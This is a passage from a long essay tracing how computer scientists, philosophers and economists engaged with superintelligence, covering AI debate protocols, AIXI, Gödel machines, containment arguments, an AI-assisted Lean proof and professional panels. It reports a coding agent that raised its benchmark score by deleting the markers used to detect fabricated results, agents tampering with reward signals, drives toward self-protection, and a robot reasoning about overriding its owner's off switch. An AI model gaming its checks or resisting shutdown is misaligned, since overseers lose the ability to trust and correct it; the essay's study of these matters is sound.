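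*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the result so that honesty is each debater's best policy on every question, not only on average. In the paper's example, Alice says that most of the papers in some field support her claim. Suppose there are 99 papers and she counts 66 as supporting it. If there is no majority, she has miscounted at least 17 of those 66, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one at random, and over a 99% chance after 16 tries. If Alice counts only 50 supporting papers, a single error would remove her majority, and Bob might have to check them all. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that her argument is that fragile. The paper also proves that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better.

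According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the judge can check a computation of *s* elementary logic steps by reading at most log<sub>2</sub> *s* + 3 bits. For about a million steps, that is 23 bits, 20 to find which step Bob disputes and three to check whether Alice got it right.

These theorems assume skilled debaters. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that two AI systems will always be equally able and that one will be truthful. They show that a single prover is enough if the final answer would survive errors in a small share of the human judgements, because the verifier can then spot-check those judgements. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be at the centre of the subject. That seems right to me as a matter of logic, because a winning honest strategy is of no use if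 training never finds it.

University theorists came to this line of work late. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied competing provers as early as 1997, but OpenAI staff wrote the 2018 paper on debate and Google DeepMind staff wrote the one from 2023. By 2026, researchers at MIT, Berkeley, the University of Texas at Austin, Haifa and Rutgers had added theorems. Their papers fully qualify as academic engagement because they are technical, build on each other and are explicitly about overseeing AI systems whose work is too complex for people to judge.

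Tests with real models have given mixed results. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) supports the claim that lying is harder, because models argued most persuasively for positions they held. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped on code and logic tasks only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave most of the benefit and rebuttals made no measurable difference, which fits poorly with the theory that the power of debate comes from many rounds. The main result of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), stated in its title, is encouraging for human oversight, but less so for plans to save human time by using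 weaker models as judges.

### AIXI and a universal measure of intelligence

A prover in these theorems is powerful but aims only to convince the verifier. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, acts in an unknown world, receives observations and rewards, and tries to collect as much reward as possible.

At each step AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far. It gives each program a weight of 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, where *L* is the program's length in bits, so that simpler explanations count for more. Then it takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Joel Veness, Hutter and others built a rough approximation that learned to play noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man.

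Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence uses the same kind of weighting. The score of an agent *π* is

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*(*π*, *μ*).

Here *μ* ranges over all computable environments that give a total reward of at most 1, *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected reward in *μ*, and *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces *μ*.

Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with *K* = 2 and a complicated one with *K* = 5. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Agent A expects a reward of 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complicated one, and agent B expects 0.6 and 1. Then

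A: 0.9/4 + 0.2/32 ≈ 0.231

B: 0.6/4 + 1/32 ≈ 0.181.

A scores higher, although B is perfect in the complicated environment. Humans have no special place on this scale. They are somewhere below the top, which AIXI occupies by construction, so superintelligence is an ordinary part of what the measure covers.

The scores depend on the programming language used to measure *K*. If the language makes the complicated environment the shorter one to describe, swapping the two values of *K*, A's score falls to about 0.078 and B's rises to about 0.269. Switching languages changes *K* by no more than a fixed amount, but that amount can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that the problem affects AIXI too. With a bad enough choice of language, AIXI starts out nearly certain that departing from some mediocre routine will end all reward, so it never tries anything else.

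### The Gödel machine

AIXI treats the agent as separate from its environment, so it cannot represent the agent changing its own program. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003 models such changes, and is the closest thing in this literature to a formal version of the self-improvement in Good's argument.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its goal and what is known about its surroundings. Alongside the problem solver, a second program searches for a proof that replacing some part of the code now would achieve more of the goal than continuing to search for a better replacement. Once it finds one, the machine makes the change. It can rewrite any part of itself this way, including the proof searcher.

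Requiring a proof makes the machine cautious and probably very slow. Many useful changes to a program look promising, but nobody could prove that they would help, and a proof is only as reliable as its axioms about the world. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine that improves itself in any important way.

Recent successors to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine no longer require a proof that a change is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and others introduced in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own code, tests each new version and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the gains came from changes to the agent's tools and working methods. In one experiment, the agent raised its score by removing the markers that the researchers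 used to detect made-up results. Schmidhuber's proof requirement would have ruled that out if the axioms had described the real goal, but an agent that keeps whatever scores well lacks that protection. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, also from 2025, chooses which versions to develop by how well their descendants perform. *Hyperagents*, from 2026, describes a system that can also change the procedure it uses to propose changes.

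AIXI, the Legg–Hutter measure and the Gödel machine are about highly capable machines in a way that the early work on interactive proofs was not. Hutter, Legg and Schmidhuber developed them while working at IDSIA, a small research institute near Lugano in Switzerland. Three connected lines of theory at one institute are sustained research, but they are weak evidence that AI researchers in general were interested.

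### Can a program check whether another will do harm?

Some theorists have used mathematics to argue that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) starts from Turing's halting problem. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

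Suppose a procedure, Harm, could always determine whether a program will harm people. For any program *T* and input *I*, a new program could be written that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program would do harm if and only if *T* stops, so applying Harm to it would determine whether *T* stops. Turing showed that no procedure can do this in every case, so Harm cannot exist.

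The proof is correct, but it has little to do with intelligence. The same reasoning shows that no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever print the number 7, yet programmers still write programs that certainly won't. Instead of judging every possible program, an engineer can choose a design she can check and refuse to run anything she can't prove safe. This is consistent with Turing's theorem, though it would mean rejecting some harmless programs.

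Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They acknowledge that engineers formally verify restricted kinds of program, such as those used in train scheduling, but say that a superintelligence would have to be able to run any program and take the state of the world as its input. This is the strongest part of their case, because even a single fixed machine becomes unpredictable in general if it can run whatever its input describes. Yet their proof assumes that *T*, however complicated, can do no harm while it runs because it has no connection to the outside world. So they have already judged one very general class of programs safe from its design alone. Computability theory doesn't answer the practical question of how much a machine could do for people under restrictions that someone can verify.

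To show how hard such questions are in practice, they pointed to "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. At the time nobody knew the record for programs with five states, because about 40 of them had not been successfully analyzed. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge did better than they expected and settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, though the general problem remains undecidable.

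### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's AI, Claude. It is the most impressive case so far of people relying on a proof beyond their ability to read. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that every zero of this function has real part ½, apart from the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it.

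There was no readable paper to go with it. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports. Even so, it took about a day to establish that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof on November 21. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

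Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the one in Mathlib. Several programs, written by different people in different programming languages, checked the proof itself, using an inert export so that any malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

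This is close to what Babai's Arthur wanted, because nobody had to trust Claude or follow its reasoning. The checker is simpler than Arthur in that it doesn't query the prover or toss coins, but it has to read the entire proof, whereas the judge in a debate might read 23 bits.

People still have to trust the checker, and a sufficiently clever prover might look for a bug in it instead of a proof. Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, plans to strengthen Lean's proof-checking component and make independent checking the default. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities used two checkers that have been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

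The case also depended on having a precise claim to check. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had put a formal statement of the hypothesis into Mathlib before the proof existed, so a proof of a subtly different claim could not pass as a proof of the hypothesis. Nobody has a comparable statement of what a safe machine would do. Wiener wrote in 1960 that people should make sure a machine's purpose is the one they really desire, but a proof checker can't help with that until someone states the purpose formally.

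## What professional societies, conferences and textbooks did

A society's panel or a conference track needs the agreement of the people who run the field, whereas a theorist can study an all-powerful prover without anyone's approval. Decisions to set up panels and tracks are the best evidence of institutional support, and very few of those made before 2008 concerned superintelligence.

Hofstadter's two symposia are the best-known academic events of that period. In 1999, Moravec and Kurzweil each published a book predicting that computers would overtake people in the coming century. At the Stanford symposium in April 2000, speakers debated whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* lists nine participants, including Hofstadter, Kurzweil, Moravec, the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, Sun Microsystems co-founder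 Bill Joy, and John Holland and John Koza, who bred programs by a kind of natural selection. Hofstadter invited nobody who believed that intelligence requires a biological brain, so the speakers could take thinking machines for granted and debate what would follow.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, called the symposium the best debate on machine intelligence "seen in academia in years", which suggests that academia had held few good ones. Recordings and a transcript survive, but Chalmers's footnote lists no follow-up.

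The first lasting conference series began in March 2008, when Ben Goertzel and others organised the First Conference on Artificial General Intelligence at the University of Memphis. They thought most AI researchers had given up on general intelligence in favour of narrow tasks. The conference became annual, and most of its papers were about how to build human-level AI. But Omohundro's paper on AI drives, presented at the first one, argued that a system with almost any goal will tend to protect itself and acquire resources, because both help it achieve the goal. In 2011, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring used Hutter's AIXI framework to study agents that can tamper with their own inputs. They found that an agent seeking reward would feed itself false signals of success.

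The AGI conferences gave institutional support to sustained research, some of it on machines far more intelligent than humans. But they were small, and their existence is weak evidence about the rest of the field.

### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

The same year, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society for AI, set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research commissioned it as AAAI's president and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. The panel's instructions, which are still on AAAI's website, mention Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity. AAAI asked the panel to consider the prospect of machines surpassing human intelligence "in a variety of ways" and to respond to concerns about losing control of them.

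Horvitz was partly reacting to people outside the field. He told the *New York Times*, in a story the *Deccan Herald* reprinted as *Oversmart robots have scientists worried*, that AAAI would have had to make some sort of statement sooner or later, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and public worry about intelligent machines.

The panel had 25 members, including the chairs. Among them were Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz, Margaret Boden and Sebastian Thrun, so it was not a fringe group. It included none of the four people whose writings Chalmers listed as exceptions to the neglect (Bostrom, Hanson, Hofstadter and Moravec), nor did it include Hutter, Legg or Schmidhuber. The panel could review their work, but none of them was there to answer objections.

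After several months of email and phone calls, 19 of the members met at Asilomar, California, on February 21 and 22, 2009. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, welcomed the association with the 1975 meeting but stressed that the biologists had met soon after pausing some of their research because they could suddenly modify genes, whereas AI researchers openly called progress in their field somewhat disappointing.

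The panel divided into three subgroups. David McAllester chaired one on the pace of AI, concerns about it, and control. It looked at the intelligence explosion and at efforts to make rules for how autonomous systems behave. David Waltz chaired another on ethical and legal questions, such as who is liable when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake, and how people will respond to machines that display emotions they don't have.

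Milind Tambe's subgroup seems to have changed its subject. AAAI's page calls it "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing". The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) used nearly the same name in *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), its announcement of a one-hour public session at the conference that July. In the interim report, dated August, the subgroup's subject is "Shorter-Term Challenges", which were privacy, cooperation between people and machines, and criminals' use of AI, for instance in malware that learns about its victims. The report gives no dates for any disruptive advance, although the panel had been asked to consider the timing of AI successes.

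Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" among members about an intelligence explosion, as well as about a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. The first subgroup advised telling people outside the field that such radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to nearer problems that people could act on.

The interim report does not explain why the panel members felt comfortable. It describes what futurists and novelists believe and says that the panel reviewed earlier writings on the intelligence explosion, but it doesn't say which step in Good's argument the members rejected. They may have had good reasons, since Good's and Solomonoff's arguments were both open to objection, but readers can't judge those reasons from the report.

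Some panel members wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds of accelerating intelligence. They thought technical work could then show how likely each kind was and what risks it carried. This is hard to reconcile with the panel's advice to assure the public that an intelligence explosion was unlikely. If members thought the idea was not yet well defined, they needed some other reason to call it unlikely. They may have thought that every version of it was unlikely, but the report doesn't argue for that.

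The members mostly doubted that superintelligence was a problem, but they agreed that it would be valuable to study how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computer systems, which is now called AI safety. Some five years later, in a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled a general feeling that careful study was needed but that there was no great urgency. He added that many researchers had since changed their minds.

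The panel's final report seems never to have appeared. In August 2009 the chairs wrote that it had "not yet been issued". Three years later, a Springer volume on the singularity included the findings, still under the title *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012). In 2026, AAAI's page offers only the chairs' report and the slides from the IJCAI session, and the page still includes the promise that the committee "will address in their report the myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties.

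AAAI, the field's main society, considered superintelligence and had some of its best people spend several months on a panel about it. This counts against any claim that computer scientists had never looked at the idea. But the panel was a review, and AAAI did not follow it with grants or posts for the research that some of its members had asked for. The panel's main legacy was another series of reviews, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which began at Stanford in 2014 with an endowment from Horvitz and his wife. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz, 2015) traced AI100's roots to the AAAI panel.

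### Russell and Norvig's textbook

IJCAI returned to the subject in August 2013 with a panel called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?" Stuart Russell of Berkeley chaired it, and the speakers included Henry Kautz, a former president of AAAI, and Anders Sandberg of Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Bryson (2013), who also spoke, reports in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* that it lasted 90 minutes, about half of them spent in "intense but cordial" discussion.

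Russell had been asking this question for almost twenty years. In 1995, he and Peter Norvig published the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which became the standard textbook in the field. A section near the end, called "What if we do succeed?", raises the possibility of good and bad outcomes and draws no firm conclusion. The mention is brief, but it reached far more students than Good's paper did.

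The second edition (2003) has a section on the ethics and risks of developing AI. Most of the risks it lists are ordinary, such as losing jobs or privacy, but the last is that success might mean the end of the human race. Students could read there about Good's ultraintelligent machine and Vinge's singularity.

The third edition (2010) said more about how things might go wrong. A machine might misjudge the state of the world, learn behaviour nobody intended, or have the wrong goal. If its goal were to minimise human suffering, the surest way to achieve it would be to kill everyone. The third edition also gave a reason for doubting the intelligence explosion, which the AAAI panel's interim report did not. Some problems need so much computing that no machine could solve them, however intelligent it was, and designing ever better machines might be one of these problems.

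That is a fair objection to intelligence growing without limit, but a weaker one to superintelligence, because a machine could be far more capable than any person and still be unable to solve the hardest problems. People find good enough solutions to many practical problems that are intractable in general, and a superintelligence could too.

This took up about six pages in a book of more than 1,100, and many students probably never reached them. Conitzer (2016), in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that introductory AI courses, including his own, typically spend a little time on basic philosophical questions and then quickly move on to techniques for things like playing Connect Four.

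The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2020) moved superintelligence to the first chapter, which quotes Turing's 1951 warning and cites Bostrom's book. The technical material in earlier editions had assumed that designers give a machine a fixed goal. The fourth edition allows for a machine that is uncertain about what people want, and shows why this uncertainty would make it willing to let someone switch it off.

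Suppose a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +60 or −40 to its owner. If it acts at once, the expected value is

½ × 60 − ½ × 40 = 10.

If it waits and leaves its off switch alone, its owner will let a good action go ahead and stop a bad one, so the expected value is

½ × 60 + ½ × 0 = 30.

The robot does better by waiting. If it were certain that the action was good, it would gain nothing by leaving the decision to her.

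The argument assumes that the owner always makes the right choice. If she makes the wrong one with probability *p*, the value of waiting falls to 30 − 50*p*, and when *p* is above 0.4 the robot does better by ignoring her. This is a serious problem for applying the method to superintelligence, because a more capable machine may more often have reason to think its owner is wrong. But students can now work on this problem with the mathematics they use in the rest of the course, which they couldn't do with the first edition's open question.

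By 2020 Russell had become one of the best-known scientists warning about superintelligence, so the new edition partly reflects his own views rather than the field's. Still, universities continued to teach from it.

### Bostrom's talk at AAAI in 2016

AAAI invited Bostrom to speak at its annual conference in Phoenix in February 2016, two years after he published *Superintelligence*. Conitzer, a Duke University computer scientist who attended, called him more controversial than any other speaker in recent memory. Some researchers complained on social media that the invitation gave him undeserved credibility. Others called for open-mindedness, though Conitzer saw none of them endorse Bostrom's ideas.

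Two of the critics at the conference had served on AAAI's 2008–2009 panel. In a discussion after the talk, Oren Etzioni, who directed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, got supportive laughs when he pointed out that Bostrom had presented no data. He quickly admitted that the lack of data was inherent in the problem. Tom Dietterich, by then AAAI's president, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiments could test the idea.

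Dietterich's question was the more useful of the two. Nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist, but parts of the argument imply predictions about existing machines. An economist could check Solomonoff's assumption about researchers and computing costs against past data, and the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 was a small experiment in self-improvement. Such results wouldn't settle whether an intelligence explosion will happen, but they are evidence about the step that Good asserted without support. Some AAAI panel members had asked for similar work in 2009, but the field had not done it when Dietterich, the society's president, in effect asked a visiting philosopher for it.

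Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, made a different objection at the end of the talk. He suggested it was as if people had responded to Watson and Crick's discovery of the structure of DNA by immediately focusing on all the ways someone could abuse it.

Vardi was right that this would have been premature in 1953, when biologists could not yet modify genes and would have had to guess at the dangers. They began joining DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, and within a few years they had agreed to a moratorium and met at Asilomar. They had about two decades between the 1953 discovery and the need for rules, and they could see the need coming. The argument for waiting works for AI only if the warning is as clear and the danger grows as slowly, which people who expect an intelligence explosion deny. Conitzer thought Vardi's point excellent but said that it "cuts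 both ways", because there must also be risks that nobody yet appreciates.

Conitzer attributed the cool reception largely to the field's hard-won scientific reputation and its preference for concrete problems. The discussion after Bostrom's talk was officially about unemployment, a more concrete problem.

At a workshop at the same conference, Conitzer spoke on a panel about keeping AI beneficial. He was there as a recipient of one of the grants that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, had made with $10 million from Elon Musk, who had publicly warned about superintelligence. Conitzer's grant was for research on how AI systems short of superintelligence could make ethical decisions, such as what a self-driving car should do when any choice is likely to hurt someone. Money given out of worry about superintelligence was thus funding academic research, but some of that research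 was on other problems.

### AI100 and its "superhuman robots"

AI100 published its first report in September 2016. AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016) opens by calling the frightening portrayals of AI in films and novels fictional, and says there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible."

The first half of this claim was a reasonable forecast. The report was about a typical North American city in 2030 and covered eight areas of life, such as transport and healthcare, so the panel could sensibly leave superintelligence out. But what a city will be like in 2030 has no bearing on whether superhuman machines are possible, and the overview gives no argument that they are impossible. The 2009 AAAI panel had been more careful, calling radical outcomes unlikely. Five of the 2016 report's 17 authors (Etzioni, Sarit Kraus, David Parkes, Peter Stone and Tambe)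 had been on that panel.

The wording leaves some room for a defence, because someone could think a cinematic "race of superhuman robots" impossible while accepting that software might one day outthink people. But the overview doesn't make this distinction, and an ordinary reader would hardly have noticed it.

Ten years later, AI100's tone was very different. A panel of 12, led by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford and including Norvig, published its third report on November 10, 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's 12 main findings. One is that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", and another is that few people had predicted even five years earlier where AI would be in 2026. The panel also told readers that the report would be out of date by the time they read it (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100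 report*).

AI100 had come to take surprising and dangerous machines seriously, a considerable change for a study that had begun by contrasting science fiction with reality. Sheila McIlraith, who chairs the committee that runs AI100, was also on the AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009. Yet none of the 12 findings mentions superintelligence or human-level AI. They mainly concern AI that already exists, on topics such as cybersecurity, military AI, investment, and fake images and video. The closest is a warning that powerful AI systems might themselves cause real harm in cybersecurity.

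### Statements, conference tracks and courses

A few professional bodies did mention superintelligence by name. In December 2016, three months after AI100's first report, the engineers' organisation IEEE published a draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, its guidance on autonomous systems, with a chapter on the safety of artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence. The 2019 edition has no separate chapter on either subject.

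AAAI's leaders were more cautious. In April 2023, soon after thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, 19 current and former AAAI leaders, including Horvitz, published their own letter. They acknowledged concerns about errors, bias, privacy, misuse and jobs, and called for more research and cooperation, but didn't mention superintelligence. AAAI's next presidential panel did finish its report, which came out in March 2025. One of its 17 chapters is about artificial general intelligence, and the panel also polled researchers.

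Conference organisers went further than these statements, because a track gives people a place to publish. In 2018, AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery started an annual conference on AI, ethics and society, though most of its papers are about present-day harms such as unfair decisions. AAAI's own conference added a special track on safe and robust AI in 2023 and one on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, in 2025. Not all alignment research is about superintelligence, but a graduate student who wanted to work on controlling machines more capable than people now had a respectable place to submit a paper, which students in 1995 or 2008 mostly lacked.

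Universities also began to teach the subject and support research on it. Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, and in 2018 he and Andrew Critch taught a graduate course there on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence. Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, taught a course on AI safety at Harvard in 2025. Computer scientists, and not only philosophers, have thus taught the subject for credit, though these examples can't establish how common such courses are.

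### When AI began to write the papers

In 2026, theoretical computer scientists had to make rules for AI that was producing results in their field. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of their leading conferences, adopted experimental policies for its 2027 edition. The programme committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

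The committee had reason to worry about volume. The previous two editions drew about 800 submissions each, and the public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions* (November 2026), showed 1,665. The total doubled despite the limit of five papers, though the limit may have kept it from rising further.

Theorists also worried about how to judge one another. A long list of recent papers used to be good evidence of ability, but it might now show only that someone had access to a good model. Lance Fortnow, who helped establish that IP = PSPACE, reported in *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) that a group of theory faculty had advised hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, plus any earlier ones. The group also urged committees to test how well candidates understand their own work.

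The STOC rules and the hiring advice address AI's effects on publishing and careers, not superintelligence. Both would be just as necessary if AI never improved again.

The video rule bears on what a scientific community should do with correct results that nobody understands, a question that a superintelligence would make much harder. For now, STOC requires that a person be able to explain the work. That is easy to defend while people can still follow the proofs with some effort. But an author could meet the rules for interactive proofs or for Lean, where only correctness counts, and still be unable to explain the result in the video. If AI systems start to produce many important theorems that nobody can explain, the organisers will have to decide whether the conference exists to collect true results or to help people understand them.

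## The response in philosophy, cognitive science and economics

Philosophers, psychologists and economists mostly took up superintelligence later than computer scientists did, which suggests that nothing peculiar to computer science explains its neglect of the subject. Awret wrote in 2012 that mathematicians, AI researchers and futurists had discussed the idea, but that until recently it had been less popular with philosophers.

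In his reply to the symposium, Chalmers recalled first considering an intelligence explosion in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. He argued that one was possible on Australian television in 1996, in a discussion with the AI researchers Rod Brooks and Doug Lenat, but he didn't develop the idea into an article until 2010. That year he and Awret planned the symposium at a party after a consciousness conference in Tucson, Arizona.

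### The symposium on Chalmers's article

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* printed 26 replies in two issues. Chalmers counted nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers among the 28 authors. Of the AI researchers, Hutter, Schmidhuber and Kurzweil thought an intelligence explosion likely. Goertzel, Murray Shanahan and Roman Yampolskiy discussed it sympathetically, and Igor Aleksander and Drew McDermott rejected it. The AAAI panel had been far more sceptical three years earlier. But Awret had invited some of the contributors and others had sent in their own papers, so these eight are not a representative sample of the field.

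McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, made the most useful objection. He pointed out that a series of improvements can go on forever and still approach a limit if each one is much smaller than the last. If the first machine is 10 points cleverer than people, the next 5 points cleverer than that, the next 2½, and so on, no machine in the series will ever be more than 20 points ahead of people. Chalmers answered that he had ruled this out by defining each step as a gain of at least some fixed size.

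That answers McDermott's formal point, but someone still has to show that such steps will occur. Chalmers relied on what he called the proportionality thesis, that a given increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the machines one can design. He thought his argument might depend largely on this and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on it. (The philosopher David Thorstad later did, in a critique of the growth assumptions behind the singularity.)

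A teacher in the audience at Berkeley proposed a good test of the thesis. Suppose we could train a superteacher, better at teaching than anyone alive. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, the superteacher could train even better ones, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers doubted this would happen, because a teacher who is 10% better than a colleague may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. He thought designing machines might be different, since the limits of the human brain would not hold it back, but admitted he had no conclusive argument.

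The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued from computability theory that ordinary computers can never create machines of a more powerful computational class. Chalmers replied that superintelligence doesn't require a more powerful class, because mice, apes and Einstein could all belong to the same one. Like the undecidability of the halting problem, the theorem Bringsjord used is correct but has little bearing on intelligence.

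The other computer scientists mostly wrote about what to do or what to expect. Schmidhuber wanted less abstract discussion because he thought his Gödel machines were already well on the way, and Chalmers asked for evidence that anyone could build one that worked well enough. Yampolskiy considered how to confine a superintelligence. He traced the problem to Butler Lampson's 1973 work on confinement in computer security, another case of relevant research done for a different purpose. Yampolskiy would never release the machine, even if it seemed benign. Chalmers thought someone would eventually build an unconfined one anyway, and that it would be better if the first such machine were benign.

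McDermott also thought environmental catastrophe and nuclear war deserved more discussion, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett said the same of our dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that people can work on more than one problem. If there is even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, he wrote, at least a hundred people or so should be thinking hard about it now. This is a modest demand, and it includes a rough estimate of how much work would have been enough, which claims of neglect usually lack.

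### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, the only economist in the symposium, agreed with Chalmers's prediction but thought it hardly needed a special argument. Human capacities have been growing for a long time. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect), and our culture and economy have grown much faster. If such trends continue, he argued, they will produce superintelligence within a few centuries without an intelligence explosion.

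Chalmers said that Hanson had ignored the time involved. At three points a decade, people would gain 90 IQ points in 300 years, which might make them superhuman but would not put them as far above us as we are above mice. Economic and cultural growth had taken about 100,000 years to produce a gap of that size, and Chalmers complained that Hanson gave no argument that another could arise within a few centuries.

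Hanson did have an argument, based on past jumps in growth rates. The number of human foragers doubled about every 100,000 years, the number of farmers doubled about every 1,000 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to a few months. The argument is thin because it extrapolates from only two earlier jumps. And if a third jump does come, the future will be so strange that it is hard to see why Chalmers's subject should count as ordinary.

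Hanson also thought conflict between people and superintelligent machines would resemble conflict between generations. Older people already depend on younger and more capable ones, and contracts such as pensions protect them, so he proposed similar contracts with machines. Chalmers doubted that people would have enough to offer in payment, or that the machines would have much reason to respect human law. Chalmers seems to have the better argument, because a pensioner can take a defaulting employer to court only if the court is stronger than the employer, and a court might not be stronger than a superintelligence.

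### An academic book on the singularity

A second group tried to make the subject respectable by publishing a book, *Singularity Hypotheses*, with Springer. In the introduction, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) distinguished an intelligence explosion in software from a "posthuman" future in which people greatly enhance their own minds and bodies, two ideas that often go under one name.

The book's editors, Amnon Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart, asked for peer-reviewed essays that would turn the singularity into a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture", according to its website, *The Singularity Hypothesis*. Most of the 20 chapters come with a critical reply by another writer, and six chapters form a part called "Skepticism". One of these six is the interim report of the AAAI panel, by Horvitz and Selman. In a reply printed with it, Itamar Arel said the report reflected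 the field's disappointment over the lack of a breakthrough. He called deep learning a promising new area and warned that dismissing human-level AI might prove a "historical mistake of epic proportions".

Hutter, hardly a neutral judge, wrote in an endorsement on the publisher's page for *Singularity Hypotheses* that the singularity had finally become a scientifically acceptable topic. At least eight people, including Schmidhuber, Goertzel, Hanson and Yampolskiy, wrote for both the book and the symposium, so the two publications are better evidence that a small circle had gained access to academic publishers than that interest was widespread.

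### Psychology and cognitive science

Psychologists and neuroscientists contributed very little, and the symposium had one of each. The psychologist, Susan Blackmore, wrote about identity and whether a person would survive being copied into a computer. The neuroscientist, Susan Greenfield, thought that AI would lack understanding. Francis Heylighen, who studies cybernetics, emphasised the body, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn emphasised culture. Chalmers replied that engineers could build these into AI, and that his argument works equally well if "intelligence" means understanding.

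Psychologists could have helped with the proportionality thesis, because they have spent a century measuring intelligence and what it predicts. They might have asked how much inventiveness increases with intelligence, and whether the gains shrink towards the top. Such evidence would cover only the human range, but Chalmers had almost no evidence of any kind. In the symposium, it was Hanson, an economist, who brought up the Flynn effect.

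Cognitive scientists can more plausibly claim early interest, mainly because of Hofstadter, but two symposia and a few chapters by one researcher do not amount to sustained research.

### Nordhaus's tests

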